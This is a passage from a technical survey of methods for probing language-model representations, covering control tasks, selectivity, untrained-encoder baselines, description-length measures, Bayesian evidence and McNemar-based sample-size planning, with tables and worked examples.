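|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Tagging | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
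| Tagging | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

On tagging, the MLP scores only 0.1 points higher than the linear probe, but it is over 20 points better at learning random tags, so its advantage on the real task could easily come from memorising. On dependencies, the MLP with one hidden layer does slightly better on the made-up rules than on real grammar.

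Low selectivity shows that the probe could have reached a high score by memorising, but it may still have relied on grammatical information in the vectors.

Control tasks still reveal misleading results. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested MLP probes on six language models, using the task of naming an object's colour. The correct colour was among the probe's ten best guesses at least 82% of the time, but the control probes did as well or better. For one Llama model, the control probe scored 88.2% and the real one 82.4%. With only about eight colours to choose from, a probe can do well by learning which answers are common.

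### Selectivity and the untrained encoder together

Hewitt and Liang also probed an untrained encoder, but they kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers that add context. This made it a harder baseline to beat than Zhang and Bowman's fully random encoder.

| Encoder | Linear: accuracy (%) | Linear: selectivity | MLP: accuracy (%) | MLP: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
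| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

The MLP is slightly more accurate on the untrained encoder than on ELMo's second layer, but this doesn't show that training added no information about parts of speech to that layer. Probes are worse at memorising random tags from the second layer, presumably because the identity of each word is harder to read there. Hewitt and Liang infer that a probe on the second layer has to get its high tagging score from something other than word identity.

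### Which restrictions made probes more selective

A smaller hidden layer worked well on tagging. When Hewitt and Liang cut the MLP from 1,000 hidden units to 10, its tagging accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 97.2%, while its control accuracy fell from 92.8% to 80.6%. Selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6, still well below the 26.0 of an unrestricted linear probe.

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, helped most on dependencies. It raised the selectivity of the MLP with one hidden layer from −0.7 to 6.2 but lowered its accuracy from 92.3% to 90.5%. The MLP thereby lost its advantage over a bilinear probe with a weaker penalty, which did better on both measures, with 91.0% accuracy and a selectivity of 7.9. An MLP with two hidden layers of 50 units remained more accurate than the bilinear probe, at 92.8%, but had a selectivity of 3.0.

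Reducing the training set from 39,832 sentences to 4,000 or 400 raised selectivity on tagging without much loss of accuracy. Hewitt and Liang suggest this is because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a separate label for every word. But part of the gain comes from the design of the control task, because a smaller training set contains fewer of the test words, which lowers the highest possible control score. On dependencies, the smaller training sets substantially reduced accuracy on the real task.

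Dropout was the most popular way to restrict probes at the time, but it mostly failed to raise the selectivity of MLPs. At a rate of 0.4, it lowered their selectivity on tagging from 4.5 to 4.1 with one hidden layer and from 4.2 to 3.4 with two. It helped the simpler probes, raising the bilinear probe's selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7. Stopping training early made little difference on tagging, though it helped MLPs somewhat on dependencies.

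These results suggest that the usual remedies for overfitting, such as dropout and early stopping, may not stop a probe from memorising words. These methods are meant to improve predictions on new sentences, but a probe that has memorised common words also predicts well on them, because they contain the same words.

### Random labels for whole sentences

A control task for words works because words recur. If "dog" appears in both the training and test sets, a probe that has memorised its random tag can use it again. Sentences rarely recur, so if an experimenter gives every sentence its own random label, the training labels don't help predict the test labels, and every probe scores at chance however much it has memorised.

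*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) illustrates this with a three-class probing task. Probes on 13 language models scored between 0.69 and 0.91 with real labels and averaged 0.332 with shuffled labels, about what guessing would give. Shuffling the labels could expose a fault in the experiment, such as test labels leaking into training. But it can't distinguish a probe that memorises easily from one that doesn't, because both score about one third, which makes selectivity just accuracy minus chance.

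A useful control task for sentences must attach its random labels to something that recurs across sentences. Suppose the real task is to predict tense, and the same verbs occur in the training and test sentences. A probe could memorise that "went" and "walked" are past forms. For the control task, the experimenter randomly assigns "present" or "past" to each verb form and gives every sentence the label of its main verb. The probe can solve this task only by extracting the verb from the embedding and memorising its label. The experimenter should report how many test sentences have main verbs that occur in the training set, since this limits the control score.

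Bigram shift is harder to imitate with a control task because the real label depends on pairs of words. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) dealt with a similar problem, in a task on word pairs, by giving each distinct pair a random label. There are more distinct pairs than distinct words, so this control task is harder than one that labels single words. A low control score could therefore mean that few pairs recur, rather than that the probe is bad at memorising.

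### Controls for sentence length

Sentence lengths also recur, and long sentences tend to have deeper grammatical trees, so a probe can predict tree depth fairly well from length alone.

In *Probing Tasks Under Pressure*, Miaschi, Alzetta and colleagues (2021) used controls to check whether probes had learned the task by themselves. They trained linear probes to predict 77 sentence properties, such as tree depth and the share of nouns, from an Italian BERT model's embeddings of 21,991 Italian sentences. In one control they shuffled each property's values across all the sentences, and in another they shuffled them only among sentences of the same length.

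The probes' predictions had an average Spearman correlation of 0.66 with the true values, and the probes did far worse on the shuffled ones. Scores on the shuffled values were slightly higher when values were swapped only among sentences of the same length, and they came closest to the real scores for properties of the tree structure. Shuffling within a length keeps the relation between length and the property but breaks every other link to the sentence, so a probe can do well on this control only by using sentence length. In a later study, *Testing the Effectiveness of the Diagnostic Probing Paradigm on Italian Treebanks* (2023), the same group again found that length can strongly confound a probe.

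This kind of control measures the score a probe could reach using one known shortcut, rather than how many arbitrary labels it can memorise. The difference between that score and the real one is what the probe gains from everything else. To control for sentence length in SentEval's tree depth task, an experimenter could shuffle the depth labels among sentences of equal length.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used both kinds of control. They copied a language model's internal vector at each token of its written-out reasoning into a run where the model had to answer immediately. A linear probe then predicted from the vector whether the copy would lead to the right answer. Copies from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising the vector's position.

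In one control, they gave all vectors at the same position a single random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising and memorising positions. In the other, they shuffled the real labels among the vectors at each position, so that only position still predicted the success rate. For Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes averaged an AUROC of 0.836 over 25 tasks, compared with 0.615 and 0.552 for the two controls. The real probe beat the shuffled-label control on all 25 tasks for both Llama and Qwen 2.5 7B. On questions about cause and effect, however, the probe for Qwen scored only 0.524, just 0.042 above its control.

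Some checks need no recurring structure. One is to probe an untrained encoder, which works for sentences as well as words. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) compares probes on trained language models with probes on the same models before any training. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which probes vectors for whole scenarios, also trains a classifier on short strings of characters from the text. If that classifier performs as well as the probe, the encoder may have added nothing beyond the wording.

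### Objections to penalising memorisation

Pimentel and colleagues agree that probes need a baseline but reject control tasks as a way to provide one. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb. In a control task, it always has the same tag, so the task is unlike language, and the ideal solution is a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for unknown words. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to prefer such probes, since a large part of knowing a language is having memorised its vocabulary.

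The objection is strong if the aim is to estimate how much information an embedding contains, but weaker if the aim is to find out whether training organised that information in a convenient way. Hewitt and Liang don't treat selectivity as the only criterion either, and they accept that an MLP may be the better choice for dependencies, where it is clearly more accurate.

Pimentel and colleagues propose altering the vectors and keeping the labels unchanged. Their control function removes the context from a word's vector and keeps only the word's identity. In English, an average of 0.64 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech remained when the probe received only the word's identity, and 0.23 bits when it received BERT's vector, so context reduced the uncertainty by 0.41 bits. For sentence embeddings, averaged word vectors could serve as a similar control. This comparison doesn't require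 sentences to recur, but an imperfect probe can still underestimate the information in either representation.

### When the two checks contradict each other

*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) reports a case where control tasks and untrained encoders led to opposite conclusions. The paper compares an MLP and logistic regression with a method that uses no separate classifier. This method learns a series of vectors to place before the input so that the language model GPT-2 produces the label itself, with its own weights frozen. The table shows accuracy in percent.

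| Method | Trained GPT-2: tagging | Trained GPT-2: control | Selectivity | Random GPT-2: tagging | Random GPT-2: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| MLP | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Logistic regression | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Two results for prompting seem to conflict. On the random GPT-2, prompting did barely better than always giving the most common tag (12.6%), so it seems to learn very little by itself. But it also had the lowest selectivity of the three methods, which suggests that it learns the most by itself.

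The contradiction arises because control accuracy depends on the encoder as well as the probe. The MLP's control accuracy was 69.6% with trained GPT-2 but 45.7% when the weights were random. A probe needs to recognise words before it can memorise their labels, and trained GPT-2 makes them easier to recognise.

It is reasonable to compare the selectivity of an MLP and logistic regression on the same embeddings, but a difference in selectivity between two encoders could just mean that one of them makes words easier to recognise. For example, in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), selectivity for two measures of grammatical dependencies was negative throughout the training of two language models, because word identity was easier to read than the real labels. It still rose steadily, so the models were learning something about dependencies.

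Untrained encoders don't provide a fixed baseline either. An MLP reached 93.8% on Zhang and Bowman's random LSTM but 47.9% on the random GPT-2. The two studies used different architectures, datasets and training procedures, and Li and colleagues trained their probe on only one pass through the data. A weak result on an untrained encoder might mean only that the probe needed more training.

### Learning grammar from the neighbouring words

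A trained encoder could pass both checks without representing grammar. *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2020) suggests that a probe may learn the grammar on its own, using only the identities of the words around the target. The paper shows that BERT's vectors contain this information. From the vector of one word, an MLP with 64 hidden units correctly identified the next word 62.3% of the time and the previous word 51.2% of the time, out of a vocabulary of 8,282. With vectors taken before BERT had added any context, the MLP was correct at most 12% of the time.

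They argue that none of the usual baselines can rule this explanation out. Control tasks test only whether the probe can memorise. An untrained encoder contains information about neighbouring words, but a trained one might store it in a form that is easier to learn from. Zhang and Bowman's neighbouring-word test weakens the explanation for their LSTMs, because the untrained encoder retained the most information about neighbouring words but was worse at tagging than the best trained encoders. The test doesn't settle whether the explanation applies to BERT.

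Kunz and Kuhlmann also found that using fewer labels doesn't always show which representation is weaker. They compared BERT's sixth layer with its initial word vectors, which contain no context. When probes were trained to predict the type of grammatical relation between two words, those using the initial vectors did better with up to 1,024 labels, and those using the sixth layer overtook them only with more. A brief look at the errors suggested that probes on the initial vectors learned easy cases faster, such as the link between "the" and its noun.

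The opposite results are compatible because the baselines differ. Zhang and Bowman's untrained encoder mixes each word with its neighbours, which makes simple clues hard to find, whereas BERT's initial vectors keep those clues easy to find. With few labels, a probe may do better with whichever encoder makes the simple clues easiest to find. The length of the vectors can also matter. Kunz and Kuhlmann joined ELMo's word vectors to copies of themselves to match the length of the next layer's vectors. With up to 2,048 labels, the lengthened vectors did better than the next layer's, although copying adds no information.

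The same problem affects any sentence embedding that preserves the words and their order. Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that probing can show how easily a classifier learns a task from an embedding, but can't distinguish grammar stored in the embedding from features that merely help the classifier learn the task.

### Test items that also occur in the training data

Some of the success of untrained encoders comes from the test data. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 datasets for probing words, phrases and pairs of phrases. They counted the test items that a lookup table could answer because the same items occur in the training set, always with the same label. These made up 97.1% of the test items in part-of-speech tagging on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of annotated news text, but only 3.4% in a task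 on relations between nouns.

They then removed those items from the test sets. On the Penn Treebank, an MLP's accuracy fell from about 97% to 84.3% with BERT, and from about 83% to 48.8% with a randomly initialised BERT. The gap between the two encoders grew from about 14 to 35 points. In 11 of the 17 datasets, the random encoder lost more accuracy than the trained one.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra take this as evidence that ordinary probes can distinguish trained encoders from random ones once the test data is clean, without the description-length measures that others have proposed. But cleaning didn't always help. When a linear probe had to decide whether two Penn Treebank words have a direct grammatical link, it scored 64.5% on the cleaned test set with BERT and 63.1% with BERT's random version. An MLP scored 86.7% and 80.1%, so the trained encoder's advantage appeared mainly with the more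 flexible probe.

An experimenter can apply the same idea to sentences, even though whole sentences rarely recur. For a tense task, the experimenter would test only on sentences whose main verb form is absent from the training set or occurs there with both labels. The probe could then not succeed by remembering which verb forms are past tense. The remaining sentences would be harder for every encoder, so the experimenter should compare trained and untrained encoders on the same reduced set, and should not compare either encoder's score on that set with its score on the full set.

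## Measuring the whole learning curve instead of one score

A probe's accuracy at one training size is a single point on its learning curve. If two encoders' curves cross, one encoder scores higher with few labels and the other scores higher with many. Both measurements can be accurate, so repeating them more carefully won't settle which encoder is better.

Whitney, Song and colleagues observed such a change between the layers of ELMo in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020). They trained an MLP to tag parts of speech and measured its average loss per label on new words. Layer 0 holds ELMo's word vectors, which don't depend on the surrounding words.

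| ELMo layer | Loss with 461 labels | Loss with 474,838 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.09 |

With 461 labels, layer 0 performs clearly better than layer 2 and about as well as layer 1. But with 474,838 labels, its loss is about twice that of layers 1 and 2.

The same paper gives an extreme, invented example of learning curves that cross. One representation is the correct label with random errors in, say, 10% of cases, so a probe can reach 90% accuracy with very few examples but never exceed it. The other is a string of $d$ bits, and the label depends on whether a fixed subset of them contains an odd number of ones. A learner that solves linear equations does little better than guessing until it has about $d$ examples, and then it makes no mistakes.

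The simplest remedy is to publish the whole learning curve. An experimenter can train the same probe on sets that grow by a roughly constant factor, such as 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 labels, and draw several random training sets at each size. The plot should show the mean and spread of results on the same test set for every encoder, including an untrained one. Plotting loss as well as accuracy helps because loss also reflects how much probability the probe gave to the correct label. Whitney and colleagues used ten training-set sizes for ELMo, with four random draws at each size.

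### The online code, step by step

A study with many layers and tasks produces too many curves to compare by eye. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) condenses each curve into a codelength, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels using a probe. Voita and Titov imagine a sender who has the embeddings and their labels, and a receiver who has only the embeddings.

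If the probe gives the correct label a probability of $p$, that label costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.15 bits, 0.5 costs 1 bit, and 0.01 costs 6.6 bits, so confident mistakes are expensive. The receiver needs the same probe to decode the labels, but sending its weights could take more bits than sending the labels directly. The online code avoids this by having the receiver train an identical probe:

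1. The two sides agree on the type of probe, the training procedure and the random seed. They divide the $n$ labels into blocks that end at positions $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$.
2. The sender transmits the first block at a uniform cost of $\log_2 K$ bits per label, where $K$ is the number of classes. With two classes, this is 1 bit.
3. Both sides train a probe on the first block. Their probes are identical because the data, procedure and seed are the same.
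4. The sender codes the second block with this probe, which has not seen those labels.
5. Both sides train a new probe on everything sent so far, code the next block with it, and repeat until no labels are left.

Adding up the bits gives

$$L = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_j \mid h_j)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels, and $y_j$ is the label of embedding $h_j$. Nobody has to send anything, because the formula needs only the probabilities from each probe. The total approximates the area under the loss curve up to $n$ labels. It is small if the probe reaches a low loss and needs few labels to get there.

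Voita and Titov split the data into eleven blocks. The first block ends at 0.1% of the data, each later block ends about twice as far in as the one before, and the last block covers the second half. For the 100,000 training sentences of bigram shift, the first block would contain 100 sentences, and a probe trained on the first 50,000 would code the last 50,000.

### A worked example in which the winner changes

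Suppose a two-class task has 10,000 labels, split into blocks that end at labels 100, 1,000 and 10,000. With encoder A, encoding takes .60 bits per label in the second block and .50 in the third. With encoder B, it takes .85 and .40.

| Labels | Bits with encoder A | Bits with encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100, at the uniform cost | 100 | 100 |
| 101 to 1,000, probe trained on 100 | 900 × .60 = 540 | 900 × .85 = 765 |
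| **Total for 1,000 labels** | **640** | **865** |
| 1,001 to 10,000, probe trained on 1,000 | 9,000 × .50 = 4,500 | 9,000 × .40 = 3,600 |
| **Total for 10,000 labels** | **5,140** | **4,465** |

A researcher with 1,000 labels would prefer encoder A, and one with 10,000 would prefer encoder B. Codelength therefore depends on training-set size, just as accuracy does.

The two measures can also rank the encoders differently at the same training-set size. With 1,000 labels, a probe has a lower loss on encoder B (.40) than on encoder A (.50). But A has the shorter codelength until 3,250 labels, where both totals reach 1,765 bits, because B's total still includes the many bits needed to encode its early labels.

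The choice of block boundaries can change which encoder has the shorter codelength. Without the boundary at 1,000, the probe trained on 100 labels would code the remaining 9,900. Encoder A would then have the shorter codelength on the same 10,000 labels, at 6,040 bits against 8,515. Studies that compare codelengths should therefore use the same block boundaries and report them.

### Codelength on control tasks

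Voita and Titov tested the online code on Hewitt and Liang's control task for part-of-speech tagging, in which every word has a random tag that a probe can only memorise. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on about 950,000 labelled words.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Codelength, real tags (kilobits) | Codelength, random tags (kilobits) |
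|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags take 302 kilobits to encode, compared with 173 for the real ones. The final accuracy doesn't show how many examples the probe needed, and memorising takes more examples than learning a general rule.

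The same experiments included a variational code, which counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights directly. It treats each weight as uncertain and uses fewer bits for weights whose exact value matters little. Training with this code also removes unnecessary units from the probe. On layer 1, the probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, while the probe for random tags kept 272 and 260. The two codes ranked the layers in the same order.

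Voita and Titov conclude that researchers who use codelength don't need to search for good probe settings. They tried ten MLPs, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. On layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of the ten settings, while codelength was always shorter for the real tags. On layer 1, the online codelength for real tags stayed between 87 and 96 kilobits. It also separated layers 1 and 2 under every random seed they tried, whereas the layers' order by accuracy changed with the seed.

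This is good evidence that codelength is stable across sizes of MLP. But the ten settings didn't include a linear probe, and all used the same number of labels, so the experiment didn't test the choices that changed the ranking in the worked example. As Belinkov notes, the measure still depends on the probe, the encoder and the data used to train each.

### Codelength on untrained encoders

In a second test, Voita and Titov kept ELMo's word vectors and replaced all the weights above them with random ones. The table gives their results for layer 1, with the trained encoder first in each pair. The last two columns, calculated from these results, show the untrained encoder's value divided by the trained encoder's.

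| Task | Accuracy (%) | Online codelength (kilobits) | Ratio of errors | Ratio of codelengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 / 95.7 | 192 / 294 | 1.95 | 1.53 |
| Phrase type | 86.4 / 77.6 | 570 / 1,081 | 1.65 | 1.90 |
| Dependency type | 94.0 / 90.3 | 74 / 106 | 1.62 | 1.43 |
| Named entities | 95.0 / 93.5 | 27 / 35 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Semantic roles | 91.9 / 84.4 | 212 / 365 | 1.93 | 1.72 |
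| Coreference | 92.9 / 90.7 | 51 / 65 | 1.31 | 1.27 |
| Relations between nouns | 75.2 / 69.1 | 8.8 / 11.8 | 1.25 | 1.34 |

Voita and Titov say that codelength shows a large difference where accuracy doesn't, but much of codelength's apparent advantage in this comparison comes from the scale on which people usually report accuracy. On part-of-speech tagging, codelength is 53% longer for the untrained encoder, and accuracy is 2.1 points lower. That accuracy gap means the probe makes almost twice as many errors on the untrained encoder. Codelength separates the encoders by a larger factor than the error rate does on only two of the seven tasks.

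Ray Choudhury and Kalra give another reason to doubt that codelength is inherently better at telling trained encoders from untrained ones. For a simple probe with $p$ parameters and a large number $n$ of labels, the codelength is in theory roughly the loss of the best-fitting probe plus $\frac{p}{2}\log n$. The second term is the same for any two encoders with embeddings of the same length, so their codelengths differ only in how well the probe fits, which an ordinary probe already measures.

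Their argument holds only when labels far outnumber parameters. For logistic regression on 4,096 dimensions and 2,000 two-class labels, the second term would be about 22,500 bits, although sending the labels without any probe takes only 2,000 bits. The approximation clearly fails for such small training sets, where differences in learning speed matter most.

The online codelength has two parts. The data part is the loss of a probe trained on all the labels, and the learning part is the rest, which comes from learning the probe. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) applies this split to RoBERTa models trained on different amounts of text. The learning part was generally smallest for the untrained models, because it is small when a probe barely learns anything. A small learning part is therefore a good sign only if the data part is small too.

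### Choosing a target loss instead of a number of labels

Whitney and colleagues criticise codelength for depending on training-set size. On ELMo, codelength favoured layer 0 with 461 labels and layer 1 with 474,838. They also object that accuracy and codelength always rank the encoders, even when there are too few labels for any encoder to do the task well.

They propose that the experimenter first choose a loss $\varepsilon$ that counts as solving the task. The sample complexity is the smallest number of labels with which the probe's expected loss is at most $\varepsilon$. The surplus description length (SDL) adds up the loss above that target:

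$$\mathrm{SDL}(\varepsilon) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\max\big(0,\;L(i)-\varepsilon\big)$$

Here $L(i)$ is the expected loss of a probe trained on $i$ labels. Once the loss reaches the target and stays there, further labels add nothing. If the loss doesn't reach the target with the available labels, the experimenter can report only a lower bound.

The table applies both measures to the encoders of the worked example.

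| Target loss | Measure | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| .60 bits | Labels needed | 100 | 1,000 |
| .60 bits | Surplus | 40 bits | 265 bits |
| .40 bits | Labels needed | More than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| .40 bits | Surplus | More than 1,140 bits | 465 bits |

Encoder A wins with the easy target and encoder B with the hard one, so the experimenter's choice of target can still decide the winner. But a target loss is easier to justify than a number of labels that happened to be available. For research benchmarks, Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw inputs and using its loss as the target. For a practical system, the target can come from the system's requirements, such as 80% accuracy.

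On the ELMo task, layer 1 needed 237,967 labels to reach the target of 0.1 nats (0.14 bits), and layer 2 needed 474,838, the largest size tested. Layer 0 never reached the target. With only 461 labels, all three results were lower bounds, so a researcher could have seen that it was too early to pick a layer.

Whitney and colleagues also consider setting the target to the best loss that any predictor could reach, and say that the surplus then stays finite. Pimentel and Cotterell argue that the surplus grows without limit for probes with continuous weights. A probe's excess loss typically shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, and the sum of these terms grows like $\log n$. The surplus does stay finite if the target is slightly above the best loss the probe can reach.

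*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) objects that computing the surplus requires practically unlimited data and an optimal loss that may be unknown. It replaces the target loss with the test loss the probe achieved, so a finite dataset is enough. But the probe's test loss changes with training-set size, so the result again depends on that size, which a fixed target prevents. The excess would also be almost zero for an encoder from which the probe learns nothing, so this measure too needs to be reported with the final loss.

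### Bayesian probes

A Bayesian probe starts with a prior, a probability distribution over its possible weights, and updates it as labels arrive. Pimentel and Cotterell measure information for a given number of labels by subtracting the probe's loss from the loss of a learner that ignores the embeddings. If the classes in the worked example are equally common, encoder A provides about .40 bits after 100 labels and .50 after 1,000, while encoder B provides .15 and .60. As the number of labels increases, this measure approaches the $\mathcal{V}$-information of the probe's family, whereas codelength keeps growing.

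They plotted this quantity at 50 training sizes, from a single example to a whole treebank, in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. At each size they drew a probe at random, either linear or with up to two hidden layers, and used the same probe design for every encoder. In English, part-of-speech information was easier to extract from ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, than from BERT or RoBERTa. With few labelled examples of dependency types, fastText's vectors already helped, but those from BERT and its relatives did not yet.

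Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, address the choice of probe. They compute the evidence, which is the probability of all the labels averaged over the weights that the prior allows:

$$p(y_{1:n}\mid h_{1:n},P)=\int p(y_{1:n}\mid h_{1:n},\theta)\,p(\theta\mid P)\,d\theta$$

$P$ is a type of probe together with its prior. A probe that is too simple fits the labels badly with any weights. One that is too flexible has many possible weights that fit badly, and these lower the average fit. The evidence is highest for the simplest probe that fits the labels well enough.

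Bayesian evidence is closely related to the online code. By the chain rule, the evidence is the product of the probabilities that a Bayesian probe gives to each label after seeing the earlier ones, so its negative logarithm is the codelength of a probe that updates after every label. Evidence also depends on the number of labels, so the encoder with the highest evidence can change with training-set size.

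Immer and colleagues chose a separate probe for each encoder, picking the one with the highest evidence. The candidates were linear probes and MLPs with one or two hidden layers of 100 units, and they also tuned the penalty on large weights. Across 28 tasks that involved predicting properties of words or word pairs, the best probe was usually non-linear, except on random vectors. Even linear probes overfitted BERT's vectors if the penalty was too weak. On some tasks, such as recognising tense, fastText had higher evidence than BERT.

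They report that random representations never beat pretrained ones. This result is weaker than it sounds because they drew a new random vector for each example, so the vector contained no information about the word or sentence. Zhang and Bowman's untrained encoder was a stronger baseline because it preserved the words. The closest equivalent in this study gives each word its own fixed random vector, but that vector contains no information about the neighbouring words.

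On two of the four sentence tasks, the best probe was linear for every encoder, and the evidence was barely higher than for random vectors. Immer and colleagues suspect that these probes mostly ignored the embeddings and predicted the most common class. If so, the preference for a linear probe doesn't indicate that the embeddings store anything linearly.

### Data order, early blocks and priors

The online codelength depends on the order of the labels, because several of the probes are trained on the first few hundred. Zhu and colleagues saw this on SentEval tasks. Their theoretical bound on the codelength's error is looser than the one for ordinary loss by a factor proportional to $n/t_1$, a ratio that equals 1,000 with Voita and Titov's blocks. Averaging the codelength over several random orders reduces this dependence.

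Zhu and colleagues also found that early blocks can take more bits to encode than they would under the uniform code, especially when their classes are unbalanced. A probe trained on 100 sentences with 4,096-dimensional embeddings can easily make wrong predictions with high confidence. Balancing the classes in the early blocks and tuning the penalty on large weights separately for each block should both help.

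Another option is to use a simpler code instead of the probe for any block where that code is shorter. *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (2026) does this in a related setting, by letting later blocks fall back to a frozen language model. The labels came from five sources of known size, from 4 to 512 bits. The estimates ranked the sources correctly and were 1.1 to 3.5 times their true size. For a probe, the fallback would be the uniform code, and each block would need one extra bit to tell the receiver which code to use.

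Variational and Bayesian measures also depend on the prior. When Zhu and colleagues used a uniform prior for the variational code, the probe usually gave every sentence the same label and scored 50%. The negative values that Pimentel and Cotterell found for BERT with few labels came partly from a weak prior. Experimenters using these measures should repeat the comparison with another reasonable prior.

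### Computing cost and recent use

The online code takes little compute because most of its probes train on few examples. With Voita and Titov's blocks, the training sets of all ten probes add up to about as many examples as the full dataset. Training one more probe on all the labels, to separate the data part of the code length from the learning part, roughly doubles the work. The encoder processes each sentence only once. Repeating the training for several orderings of the data multiplies the compute, but Whitney and colleagues needed only about an hour on one graphics processor for their ELMo experiment. The variational code requires a special probe and long training, at least 200 passes through the data in Voita and Titov's experiments.

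Researchers still use codelength, often for questions other than sentence structure. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) applies the online code to features of speech sounds, and *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) applies it to gender. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) use it to test whether explanations help predict a model's answers. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) combines it with a control task to study a time-series model.

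Many of these studies report compression, which compares the codelength with the length of a uniform code for all the labels, but they define it differently. The study of speech sounds and *MultiContrievers* (2024), a study of text retrieval, divide the uniform code's length by the codelength, so higher values are better. The study of gender uses the inverse ratio, so lower values are better.

The study of speech sounds uses compression to make datasets of different sizes comparable. Normalizing by the uniform code length corrects for the larger number of labels to send, but the probe still has more labels to learn from. In the worked example, going from 1,000 to 10,000 labels raises compression from 1.56 to 1.95 for encoder A and from 1.16 to 2.24 for encoder B, so the encoders' ranking still reverses.

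## Estimating how many labelled sentences a comparison needs

Comparing two encoders requires choosing a training size and a test size. Training size affects what each probe can learn, and therefore the true gap between their scores. Test size affects how precisely the experimenter can measure that gap. Enlarging one set doesn't make up for a shortage in the other. For example, 500 test sentences are too few to detect a one-point gap, however many sentences the probes were trained on. Test size is easier to plan because a standard formula gives it from the gap one wants to detect and the share of sentences on which the two probes disagree.

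### Counting disagreements with McNemar's test

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe McNemar's test as the standard way to compare two classifiers on the same test items. It uses only the sentences that one probe gets right and the other gets wrong. Let $n_{10}$ be the number that only probe A gets right, and $n_{01}$ the number that only probe B gets right. If the probes are equally accurate, these counts should be similar. The test measures how unequal they are:

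$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n_{10}-n_{01})^2}{n_{10}+n_{01}}$$

For equally accurate probes, this value exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so researchers usually call a difference above that threshold significant.

Suppose probe A scores 73% and probe B 70% on 2,000 sentences, and they disagree on 400 of them. A is then right on 230 of the 400 and B on 170, which gives 60²/400 = 9, well above the threshold. If they disagreed on 1,000 sentences, the split would be 530 to 470 and the result only 3.6. The same three-point gap is therefore easier to attribute to chance when the probes disagree on more sentences.

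The threshold of 3.84 is an approximation that works badly when there are few disagreements. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* switches to the mid-p version of the test when there are fewer than 20. Mid-p calculates the probability directly, treating each disagreement as a coin toss, but gives the observed split half weight. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) recommend mid-p as a compromise in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, because the fully exact test is too cautious and the approximate one often gives more false alarms than it should.

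### How many test sentences to label

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when it exists. Researchers often treat 80% as the minimum. If $d$ is the share of sentences on which the probes disagree and $g$ is the gap in accuracy, the number of test sentences needed is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{d}+0.84\sqrt{d-g^2}}{g}\right)^2$$

R. J. Connor published this formula in 1987, and *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator* uses it. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With disagreement on 20% of sentences, detecting a 3-point gap takes about 1,740 test sentences, and detecting a 1-point gap takes about nine times as many, or 15,700.

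| Probes disagree on | To detect 5 points | To detect 3 points | To detect 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of sentences | 310 | 870 | 7,850 |
| 20% | 630 | 1,740 | 15,700 |
| 30% | 940 | 2,610 | 23,500 |

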